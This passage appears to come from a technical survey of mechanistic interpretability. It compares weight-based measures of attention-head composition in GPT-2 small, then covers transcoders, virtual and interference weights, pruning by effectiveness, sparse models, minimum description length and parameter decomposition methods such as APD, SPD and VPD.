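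In a two-layer model with two clear previous-token heads, the projection kernel was high for the links from both heads to the strongest induction head and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of these two links, and it was also fairly high for many unrelated pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree across all pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the ones an analyst would look at, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19. The choice of measure therefore largely determines which links look important.

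To judge which is better, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the pairs by each measure and checked how early the ranking brought up 36 heads with known roles. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| How the later head reads | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

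Since a quarter of the heads count as correct, a random ranking should score roughly 0.25. The composition score is no better than chance for queries or values, and the projection kernel is only slightly better than chance for values. Two general-purpose similarity measures did best for values, scoring 0.409 and 0.428. The projection kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

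This test credits a pair for containing heads with known roles, even if the two heads are unrelated, so the individual links are more informative. The 20 highest values for queries include the links from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, and the 20 highest for keys include links from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. The projection kernel recovers the kind of link for which Merullo and colleagues found no dominant mode. But it gives low values to some published links, such as those from the heads that detect repeated tokens to the keys of the inhibition heads.

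When strength is ignored, a direction that the later head barely reads counts as much as its strongest one. However, ignoring strength simplifies the analysis of models with rotary position embeddings. The rotation changes the QK matrix from one distance to the next but doesn't change the subspace that the queries or keys read, so a single value covers every distance.

### Following the signal on a given text

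Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, keep the modes but choose among them by running the model. They split an attention score in GPT-2 small into its 64 terms, one for each mode of W_QK, with the biases included. Their tracing method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a head that puts more than half of its attention on one earlier token.
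2. Separate the terms of that score into signal and noise. The noise is the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. With terms of 6, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the last three are noise and the first two are signal.
3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions, at the attending position for queries and at the attended position for keys.
4. Keep the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, and repeat the procedure from each of them.

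Only the modes come from the weights. The attention pattern, the size of each term, the outputs of the earlier heads and the normalisation divisor all require activations. The method needs only one run per prompt. It removes nothing during the trace, so compensation cannot distort the result.

The signal usually consisted of 20 modes or fewer, and often of only two or three. This was true on ordinary text as well as on sentences with two names. Head 8.6 used about the same six modes on most prompts. Head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole tokens. When a head was not attending strongly to a token, a small but entirely different set of modes accounted for the score. A list of matching modes from the weights alone would include both sets, without showing which one matters on a given text.

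Tracing back from head 9.9 with the whole residual stream produced a long list of earlier heads that obscured the known links. With the signal directions alone, inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 stood out. Over 256 prompts, the most frequent links involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 published heads that the trace could have reached. The other ten may be mistakes or heads that earlier work missed. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

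Franco and Crovella tested the links by removing or doubling the signal that one head sends to another. Removing it usually made the model worse at the task and doubling it usually made the model better, even though these changes typically altered the residual vector's length by less than 1%. In one exception, removing certain signals only at the input to name mover 9.6 lowered its attention scores as expected but improved the model's answers. The method follows only positive contributions, so it can miss heads that keep attention away from a token.

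### From a possible route to actual use

Once we have analyzed what a single head can write, composition analysis shows where that output can go. A head in GPT-2 small can affect the predictions only through later heads or MLPs, or directly through the unembedding. If none of these can read any direction the head writes, the head cannot affect the predictions, so its capacity is idle on every text.

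This is a strong argument, but it will rarely apply to a whole head. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons reading a 768-dimensional stream, so it probably ignores few directions completely. In practice, composition narrows the search by ranking the routes between heads. An analyst looking for heads that steer a name mover can start with the pairs that overlap most before checking the thousands of others.

A pair of heads can rank high even when one has little effect on the other. Dividing W_O by 1,000 would leave both the composition score and the projection kernel unchanged, although the head would then write almost nothing. Both measures are also unsigned, so they cannot show whether one head helps or opposes another.

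Even a strong match between two heads may have no effect, because the writing head and the reading head must be active on the same text and at the right positions. A head that writes only on computer code cannot influence a head that attends to content only in encyclopedia articles, and a head that writes only at the last token cannot affect the keys at earlier positions. *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, a page in the Mechanistic Validity guide, correctly states that a connection in the weights shows that the wiring exists, but not that the model uses it on any particular input. However, the page's formula multiplies W_O directly by W_Q, and the norm of that product depends on the arbitrary choice of query coordinates.

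Merullo and colleagues found that the strongest mode of head 8.3 composes with the queries of name mover 9.9 more than any mode of any other earlier head does. Yet removing that mode lowered their measure of inhibition on sentences with two names by less than 0.01. By that measure, the mode is nearly idle on these sentences.

It may be in use elsewhere. On web text, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. In test sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it put about 35% of its attention on the noun when the noun suited the verb, and about 5% when it did not. Merullo and colleagues then took texts where head 8.3 was active and added a large multiple of the mode's output direction to the residual stream. Head 9.9's attention to the word head 8.3 had picked out rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied a lot between examples. They used the composition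 score to decide where to look for a use, but they had to run the model on text to find even this tentative evidence of one.

A low score doesn't rule out influence either, because the scores cover only direct links between heads. Five MLPs lie between a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 9. Any of them could read the first head's output and write along a direction that the second head reads, even if the two heads have no overlap. An intermediate component can also erase a signal before it reaches a later head that is well matched to read it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons and heads that seem to write the negative of what they read.

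Normalisation complicates this further because its divisor varies with the text, so the same output from an earlier head can have a large effect in one text and a small effect in another. The learned scale also matters. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that composition scores changed substantially after standard preprocessing of the weights, which includes folding this scale into the neighbouring matrices.

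## Large weights between features that do nothing or do harm

Composition analysis multiplies the matrices of one attention head by those of another, but it can't extend the product through an MLP because GELU is nonlinear. Researchers instead train a substitute for the MLP whose features connect to the rest of the model through fixed weights. This lets them study weights between interpretable features instead of between whole heads. But some of the largest of these weights hardly ever affect a prediction, and others make predictions worse.

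### Transcoders and virtual weights

The substitute is a transcoder, a wider network that imitates an MLP while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

where x is the MLP's input and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

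‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the imitation, the second penalises active units, and λ sets the balance between them. Each unit is a feature, with an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) that determines which inputs activate it and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec) that it writes to the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder also finds features, but it reconstructs activations at one point in the model and leaves the MLP in place, so its features still connect through the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both for the same layer of Pythia-410M, and looked for patterns without knowing which features came from which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, so the two kinds seem about equally readable.

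Because every layer adds its output to the stream, feature i of one transcoder contributes

z_i × (dec_i · enc_j)

to the input of feature j in a later layer at the same token, leaving out normalisation. The activation z_i varies with the text, but the dot product does not. This dot product is the virtual weight V_ij. If it is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 3, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j, before the bias and ReLU. On a route through an attention head, the virtual weight is enc_j · (W_OV dec_i), and the contribution also depends on how much the head attends to the token where feature i is active.

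Multiplying W_E^T by enc_j gives the direct effect of every token in the vocabulary on feature j. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests that the feature detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones. Dunefsky and colleagues reached this interpretation without needing any example texts.

Virtual weights depend on the texts used to train the transcoder as well as on the original model's parameters. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLP from the activations those texts produce, and it may do so poorly on other texts.

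### Why a narrow stream forces unwanted weights

Suppose one layer has three features, and each should activate its own counterpart in the next layer. The ideal table of virtual weights has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 3. If the stream between the layers has only two dimensions, the table's rank is at most 2. If all three diagonal entries are nonzero, at least one off-diagonal entry must then be nonzero too.

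The same unwanted weights can have no effect on some inputs and do harm on others. In Shi and colleagues' example of three features 120 degrees apart, the diagonal entries are 1 and all the others are −0.5. ReLU removes the error when only one feature is active, but when features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each of their targets receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should.

Real models have far more features. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million virtual weights between them, and in GPT-2 small all of these are computed from vectors of 768 numbers. If the features were unrelated and their vectors had length one and random directions, a typical virtual weight would be about 0.036 in size, but the largest would reach about 0.2 by chance.

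Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such unwanted connections, called interference weights, in small artificial networks. One network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. When they trained it twice from different random seeds, the wanted weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The wanted weights in this network were also mostly larger than the rest. But in a second network, which compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and computed a more complicated function of them, the sizes of the two kinds overlapped heavily, so discarding the small weights would remove some wanted weights and keep some interference weights.

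Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the value it would ideally have without the narrow stream, and the other measures how removing the weight changes the loss. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so the researchers tested substitutes that take less, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These substitutes looked more promising for finding the weights that matter most than for finding every useful weight. The researchers describe all these results as very preliminary.

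Some researchers suspect that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, a weight that is irrelevant on ordinary text might matter a great deal on text from an attacker. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore most interference weights, but they say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

### Weighting by coactivation

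Two features can have a large virtual weight even if no text ever activates both. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that earlier circuit-tracing work at Anthropic found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose two features were never active together across millions of tokens. This suggests interference but does not prove it, because the sample might have missed the texts where a connection matters.

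An obvious correction is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how its two features behave on text. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Anthropic's researchers adopted from Dunefsky and colleagues, averages the source's contribution over all tokens and counts it as zero where the target is inactive. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which they introduced themselves, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

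ERA_ij = V_ij E[z_i 1(z_j > 0)], and TWERA_ij = V_ij E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j].

E is the average over tokens, and 1(z_j > 0) equals 1 when feature j is active and 0 otherwise. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4 whenever it is active, and connects to four targets:

| Target | Virtual weight | Where the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Only where the source is inactive | 0 | 0 |
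| B | 0.1 | On 10% of tokens, always with the source | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | On 0.1% of tokens, always with the source | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| D | −5.0 | Only where the source is inactive | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the large weight to A. ERA also ranks C far below B because C is rare, while TWERA ranks them equally. But both give D a score of zero, even though the source may be what keeps D inactive, so neither can distinguish a connection that always suppresses its target from one that is never used.

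A more basic objection is that these corrections make the analysis depend on a dataset again. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that TWERA values often differ greatly from the raw virtual weights, which makes the results sensitive to the choice of texts. Replacing a collection of stories with a collection of code can change the ranking of connections even though the weights stay the same.

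The correction seems to help. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested a version of it on three image transformers. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, and multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features were active together. For each of 50 image classes, they picked the ten features with the strongest connections, set them to their average activations, and measured classification accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the ranking found more important features.

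| Model | Unedited | Corrected weights | Raw weights | Coactivation alone | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The corrected weights did better than the raw weights or the coactivation statistics, so the raw weights and the statistics each contain information that the other lacks. Small differences in the table mean little, since ablating random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06. The test removes whole features, so it doesn't show that the individual connections are right.

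### Describing features without a dataset

WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, avoids the dataset by assuming that only unusually large weights are meaningful. It describes a transcoder feature in three steps:

1. Multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, and keep the tokens whose scores stand out. The threshold is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
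2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers. Where one exceeds 3 standard deviations, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature.
3. Run the model on the candidate input tokens and keep only those that activate the feature.

This produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share fell in the middle layers, where many features respond to context instead of particular tokens.

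To judge the descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared them with two sets of descriptions based on texts that strongly activate each feature. They tested about 250 features per layer, with a language model as the judge:

| Score | What it measures | Result for WeightLens |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature | Generally higher |
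| Responsiveness | Whether the feature is more active on those texts than on random ones | Generally higher |
| Purity | Whether the feature is active mainly on texts that fit the description | Lower |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature moves the output in the direction described | Low for all methods |

The lower purity suggests that the token lists are often correct but incomplete, because the features also respond to context patterns that the lists omit. Where WeightLens found no valid description, descriptions based on activating texts tended to be poor too. The 58.8% may therefore partly reflect how many features in GPT-2 small have simple triggers.

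WeightLens is good evidence that weights can show what a feature responds to without a large collection of texts. It still runs the model in the third step, a check that Golimblevskaia and colleagues added because strong connections in the weights did not always have the expected effect in context. The check does not cover the tokens that a feature promotes in the output, so an interference weight there could end up in the optional part of the description. Testing isolated tokens also shows only that the feature can respond to them, not how often it does so in real texts.

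### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

It can be badly wrong to assume that the largest weights are meaningful. Turner and colleagues found a clear example in a one-layer transformer they had trained on English text and code. The model has a width of 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP, and adding the transcoder's errors back to the logits gives the expanded model the same outputs as the original.

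The inputs to the expanded model are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 in all. Its virtual weights fall into six families:

| Connection | Size of the table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
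| Input to feature through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input in a head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

The training text contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", and after the token "IN" the model has to predict "E". The direct path from the current token and position to the logits gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". All three paths also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

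The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the logits belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. An analyst who didn't know this might look for an obscure pattern the model had learned. Turner and colleagues see no reason for the weight to be so large if the model could have learned each virtual weight separately, so they attribute its size to the narrow residual stream.

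### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

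The vector a holds the weight's contribution to each logit, and Var_p is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its output probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the softmax cancels the change. For a weight that leads directly to the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

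where s is the activation of the source and p_j is the probability of token j. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million then has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 20,000 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when one removes the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For a weight to the logit of token j,

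helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + s w 1(j is the next token)].

Removing the weight of 1 to the token with a probability of 0.3 raises the loss by 0.79 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 if another token does. The weight therefore helps on average only if that token comes next more than 21% of the time. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so removing the weight between them can only lower the loss there.

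But the harm is tiny, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. The "utions" weight has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by a few other plausible continuations in capitals.

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. In one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful and promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. In another, which responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

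For a third feature, reading only the largest positive input weights would give the wrong explanation. The feature responds strongly to line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, but those weights come from positions in the text. The positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The direct weight from the line-break token is small. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code, and the strongest negative weights, which come from other whitespace tokens, keep the feature inactive at those tokens.

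Turner and colleagues then sampled 1,111 weights from all six families to see whether these patterns hold in general. The least effective weights had helpfulness close to zero, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all virtual weight sizes, so size alone was a much poorer guide to helpfulness than effectiveness was.

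Both measurements use text as well as the weights. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness over about 537 million tokens and estimated helpfulness over as many as a billion, because the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Both results apply to the model's training distribution.

### How many weights are left

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

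| Share of virtual weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much worse than removing them by effectiveness at every level of pruning. But even after removing 85% by effectiveness, the expanded model still has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues pruned the expanded model to about 1% of its weights, roughly the original parameter count, it performed much worse.

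All the virtual weights come from the same small set of matrices, so changing one of the original parameters changes many virtual weights at once, and no edit to those parameters removes just one virtual weight. Idle virtual weights can therefore be a by-product of parameters that the model uses heavily, and these figures don't mean that 70% of the original parameters are idle.

Helpfulness would be a better criterion for pruning, but calculating it for all 331 million weights would take too much compute. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. That figure alone is weak evidence, since random error would make about half of all useless weights look helpful. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample still qualified as helpful. Keeping all such weights would leave tens of millions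 to interpret in a single-layer model.

Most of these helpful weights contribute very little. By the paper's estimate, keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the summed positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. The first figure is encouraging because it amounts to about 8 million weights, less than three times the original parameter count. But it is based on fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and it assumes that the effects of removing weights one at a time add up. Nobody has checked how well a model with only those weights would predict text.

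Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary for reading a whole model from its weights, but not sufficient. They doubt that a better way of scoring individual weights would help much, and they think the larger obstacle is the basis, the choice of units that the weights connect. For example, if each of 1,000 nouns makes each of 1,000 verbs more likely by the same amount, connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights. Adding one unit for nouns and one for verbs reduces this to 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the noun unit, one from the noun unit to the verb unit, and 1,000 out of the verb unit.

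This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found a basis in which this model is sparse. The statistics of language it has learned may include many small regularities that no choice of units can summarise. Some of the transcoder's features still had several unrelated meanings, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. A better transcoder or a longer training run might therefore change the figures. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into learned parts, is one way to search for a better basis, although Turner and colleagues expect that multiplying these parts together will produce similar interference.

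### Training models with few weights

Another approach is to force most of a model's weights to be zero during training. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers this way and then learned masks to find the circuit for each task. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, and increasing model size improved this trade-off. Another method keeps the original model and trains cross-layer transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones.

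Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined whether the remaining weights in sparse models are individually interpretable. They sampled weights from the MLPs and found the positions in text where setting each weight to zero changed the predictions most. They then gave a language model the text around those positions, and it wrote short Python functions to pick out such positions. For instance, one weight in a model of Python code affects predictions at the words "import" and "from".

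They tested each function by keeping the weight only at the positions the function picked out. This should undo at least 75% of the damage from deleting the weight completely, while keeping the weight only at the other positions should undo at most 25%. The function also had to pick out no more than half of all positions, since a function that picked out every position would pass without describing anything. In the strictest version, the average score had to hold up on ten new samples of text.

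| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model of Python code, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Story model with no sparsity constraint | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training texts. The sparse model's rate was about six times the other's. The absolute figures depend on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models was the same with every writer tried.

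Sparse models also contain more weights whose removal has a sizeable effect, and about a quarter of those weights passed the strictest test. A dense model spreads its computation over many weights that each do very little, so for most of its weights the test has almost no effect to measure. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of describing small effects rather than from a lack of structure in the dense model.

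A description that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions of these weights distinguish single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which is more precise than labeling the whole neuron "detects digits". But they don't explain how the model uses the length of a number.

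Sparse training also produces a new model, and understanding that model does not explain an existing dense one, which may solve the same task differently.

According to Turner and colleagues, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' approach and found that, even in a sparse model, a small and interpretable circuit can be unfaithful to the model's computation. A search for the smallest circuit with a low loss can select weights that produce the right answers in a different way from the full model, so size and loss alone are not enough for choosing a circuit.

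## Minimum description length: counting only the parameters the data requires

Pruning reduces the number of weights but raises the loss, and the two have different units, so it is unclear when to stop. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both in bits.

Imagine sending a long text to someone who has no language model. One can first send a model and then use its predictions to compress the text. The length of the whole message is

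L(model) + L(text given the model).

Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model with the shortest two-part code, a message that first describes the model and then encodes the data using the model's predictions. A token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. A larger model lengthens the first part but may shorten the second by predicting better.

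### When a smaller matrix pays

W_OV for a head in GPT-2 small is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64. W_O and W_V together hold 98,304 numbers, but 4,096 of these only reflect the arbitrary choice of value coordinates, which leaves 94,208 free parameters. A matrix of this size and rank r has r(1,536 − r) free parameters, so a rank-8 version has 12,224. At 8 bits per parameter, cutting the rank from 64 to 8 saves 81,984 × 8 = 655,872 bits.

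Suppose the cut makes the model slightly worse, so that each token of text takes 0.001 bits more. On 100 million tokens, this adds 100,000 bits, and the cut pays. On a billion tokens, it adds a million bits, and the larger matrix gives the shorter message. The break-even point is at about 656 million tokens, and it moves with the cost per token:

| Extra bits per token after the cut | The cut pays below |
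|---|---|
| 0 | Any length of text |
| 0.00001 | 65.6 billion tokens |
| 0.001 | 656 million tokens |
| 0.1 | 6.56 million tokens |

The same head could be in the first row for encyclopedia articles and in the last row for computer code.

The model's part of the message can't separate used from idle capacity, and minimizing it alone would reduce any matrix to zeros. Parameters are worth keeping only if they shorten the text's part, and that saving depends on the amount and kind of text. For the head with W_QK = diag(10, 1), MDL would drop the strong mode for texts of A and B and the weak mode for texts of A and C.

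With enough text, almost any weight that improves prediction saves more bits than it takes to store. A small language model discussed below processed about 52 billion tokens in training. On that much text, an 8-bit weight meets this condition if it saves more than 0.00000000015 bits per token. This threshold is thousands of times smaller than the effects that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could distinguish from noise when they removed single weights. MDL therefore defines "nearly idle" exactly, but the effects involved are often too small to measure.

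The example also assumes that the eight strongest modes are the right ones to keep. Another rank-8 matrix, chosen for its effect on the text, might add far less than 0.001 bits per token. Applying MDL properly requires searching over possible descriptions of the network, which parameter decomposition attempts to do.

### Describing what a network uses on each input

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components, θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C. Each component has as many entries as the network has weights, so it can span several neurons, heads or layers. For example, if a model has learned that the sky is blue, one component might contain all the weights that store this fact, wherever they are.

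A good decomposition, on their account, is one that needs few bits to describe which components the network uses on each input. If there are C components, naming an active one takes log₂ C bits. Stating how strongly it acts takes a further α bits for each unit of its rank, summed over all its matrices:

description length on x = Σ over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank of P_c).

With 1,024 components and α = 8, a list of 20 active rank-one components takes 20 × (10 + 8) = 360 bits. Giving a strength for every component, active or not, would take 8,192 bits. If two rank-one components are always active together, merging them shortens their description from 36 bits to 10 + 16 = 26, because the merged component needs only one name.

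The formula measures how briefly one can state which components the network uses on an input, given a fixed list of them. Unlike the two-part code in the example above, it leaves out the bits needed to store the components themselves.

Neither the number of active components nor the rank changes smoothly, so gradient descent can't minimise the formula directly. APD instead uses three losses that it can minimise:

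1. It trains the components to sum to the original weights. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c.
2. For each input, it runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. It adds up only the k components with the largest attributions and runs the network again with this sum as its weights. The minimality loss is the difference between the two outputs. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also matched some of the activations inside the network.
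4. It penalises the active components for having high rank. The simplicity loss is the sum of σ^p over all the singular values σ of their matrices, with p between 0 and 1. For small p, every singular value well above zero adds about 1, so the sum approximates the rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks in which they already knew what the parts should be. In two of these networks, which store features in superposition, each feature has its own column in the weight matrix. Two others compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, although they have only 50 neurons.

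| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Average cosine with the true columns 0.998, length 89% of the true length |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Average cosine 0.996, length 94% of the true length |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | A component for each function, though some partly computed a second one |
| 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | Components that span both layers, with more of them mixing two functions |

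The matrix in the first network has rank 2, so SVD cannot return its five parts. To check the third network, Braun and colleagues removed random halves of the components. The output changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, and much more if they removed those too.

APD's components came out too short, and the method often needed a lot of tuning. The user has to choose k, but nobody knows how many components an input to a real model should need. If k is too large, the work of one component spreads over several. APD also needs a great deal of memory, because every component is as large as the network. Finally, its gradient-based attributions can be wrong. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the scores have almost no effect, so the attribution is close to zero even if removing the component would move the attention elsewhere.

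### Causal importance

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components, the choice of k and the gradient estimates. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, W ≈ Σ U_c V_c^T. Like an SVD mode, a subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another. But the directions of different subcomponents need not be orthogonal, and there can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix.

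Each subcomponent has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on every input x. If the importance is 0, one should be able to remove the subcomponent, fully or partly, without changing the output. If it is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. SPD tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0.4 gets a random strength between 0.4 and 1, and one with an importance of 0 can get any strength from 0 to 1.

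The random strengths matter because removing everything judged unimportant at once can hide a mistake. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would appear unimportant in a test that only removes them together. With random masks, the two usually have different strengths, so the logit changes and SPD has to give both a high importance.

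It would take too many runs to measure importance directly, so a small network for each subcomponent predicts it from V_c · a, where a is the vector that the matrix multiplies. SPD trains these networks together with the subcomponents, using four losses:

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_random masks + β₂ L_one layer at a time + β₃ Σ g_c(x)^p.

The two middle terms compare the masked network's output with the original output. One masks every layer, and the other masks a single layer in each run. Without the last term, giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 would be a perfect but useless solution.

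SPD recovered the known parts in all the toy networks that APD had been tried on, and it avoided the shrinkage. It also worked on a superposition network with an extra identity matrix in its hidden layer and on a deeper version of the cross-layer network, both nearly impossible to decompose correctly with APD. However, SPD splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues could tell which subcomponents belonged together in the toy networks because they knew the mechanisms in advance.

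### Making the test adversarial

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the approach to a whole language model. Training with random masks alone was not enough, because an optimiser could still find permitted masks that made the match to the original output worse than random. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), therefore also trains against masks that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible. The optimiser can weaken a subcomponent only as far as that subcomponent's importance allows.

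VPD aims for "mechanistic faithfulness", which means that any set of components that includes the ones important for an input should reproduce the model's original output on that input. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, plus one more component to make up the difference between their sum and the real weights. Each text would then need just one component, and the components would sum to the original weights, but they would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. VPD rules this out because switching on components made for other texts would ruin the output.

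VPD has five losses:

L_VPD = β₁ L_adversarial masks + β₂ L_random masks + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_remainder.

The importance loss again penalises high importance. The remainder is the part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out. VPD gives it an importance of 0, and the optimiser can also remove it. The last term keeps the remainder small.

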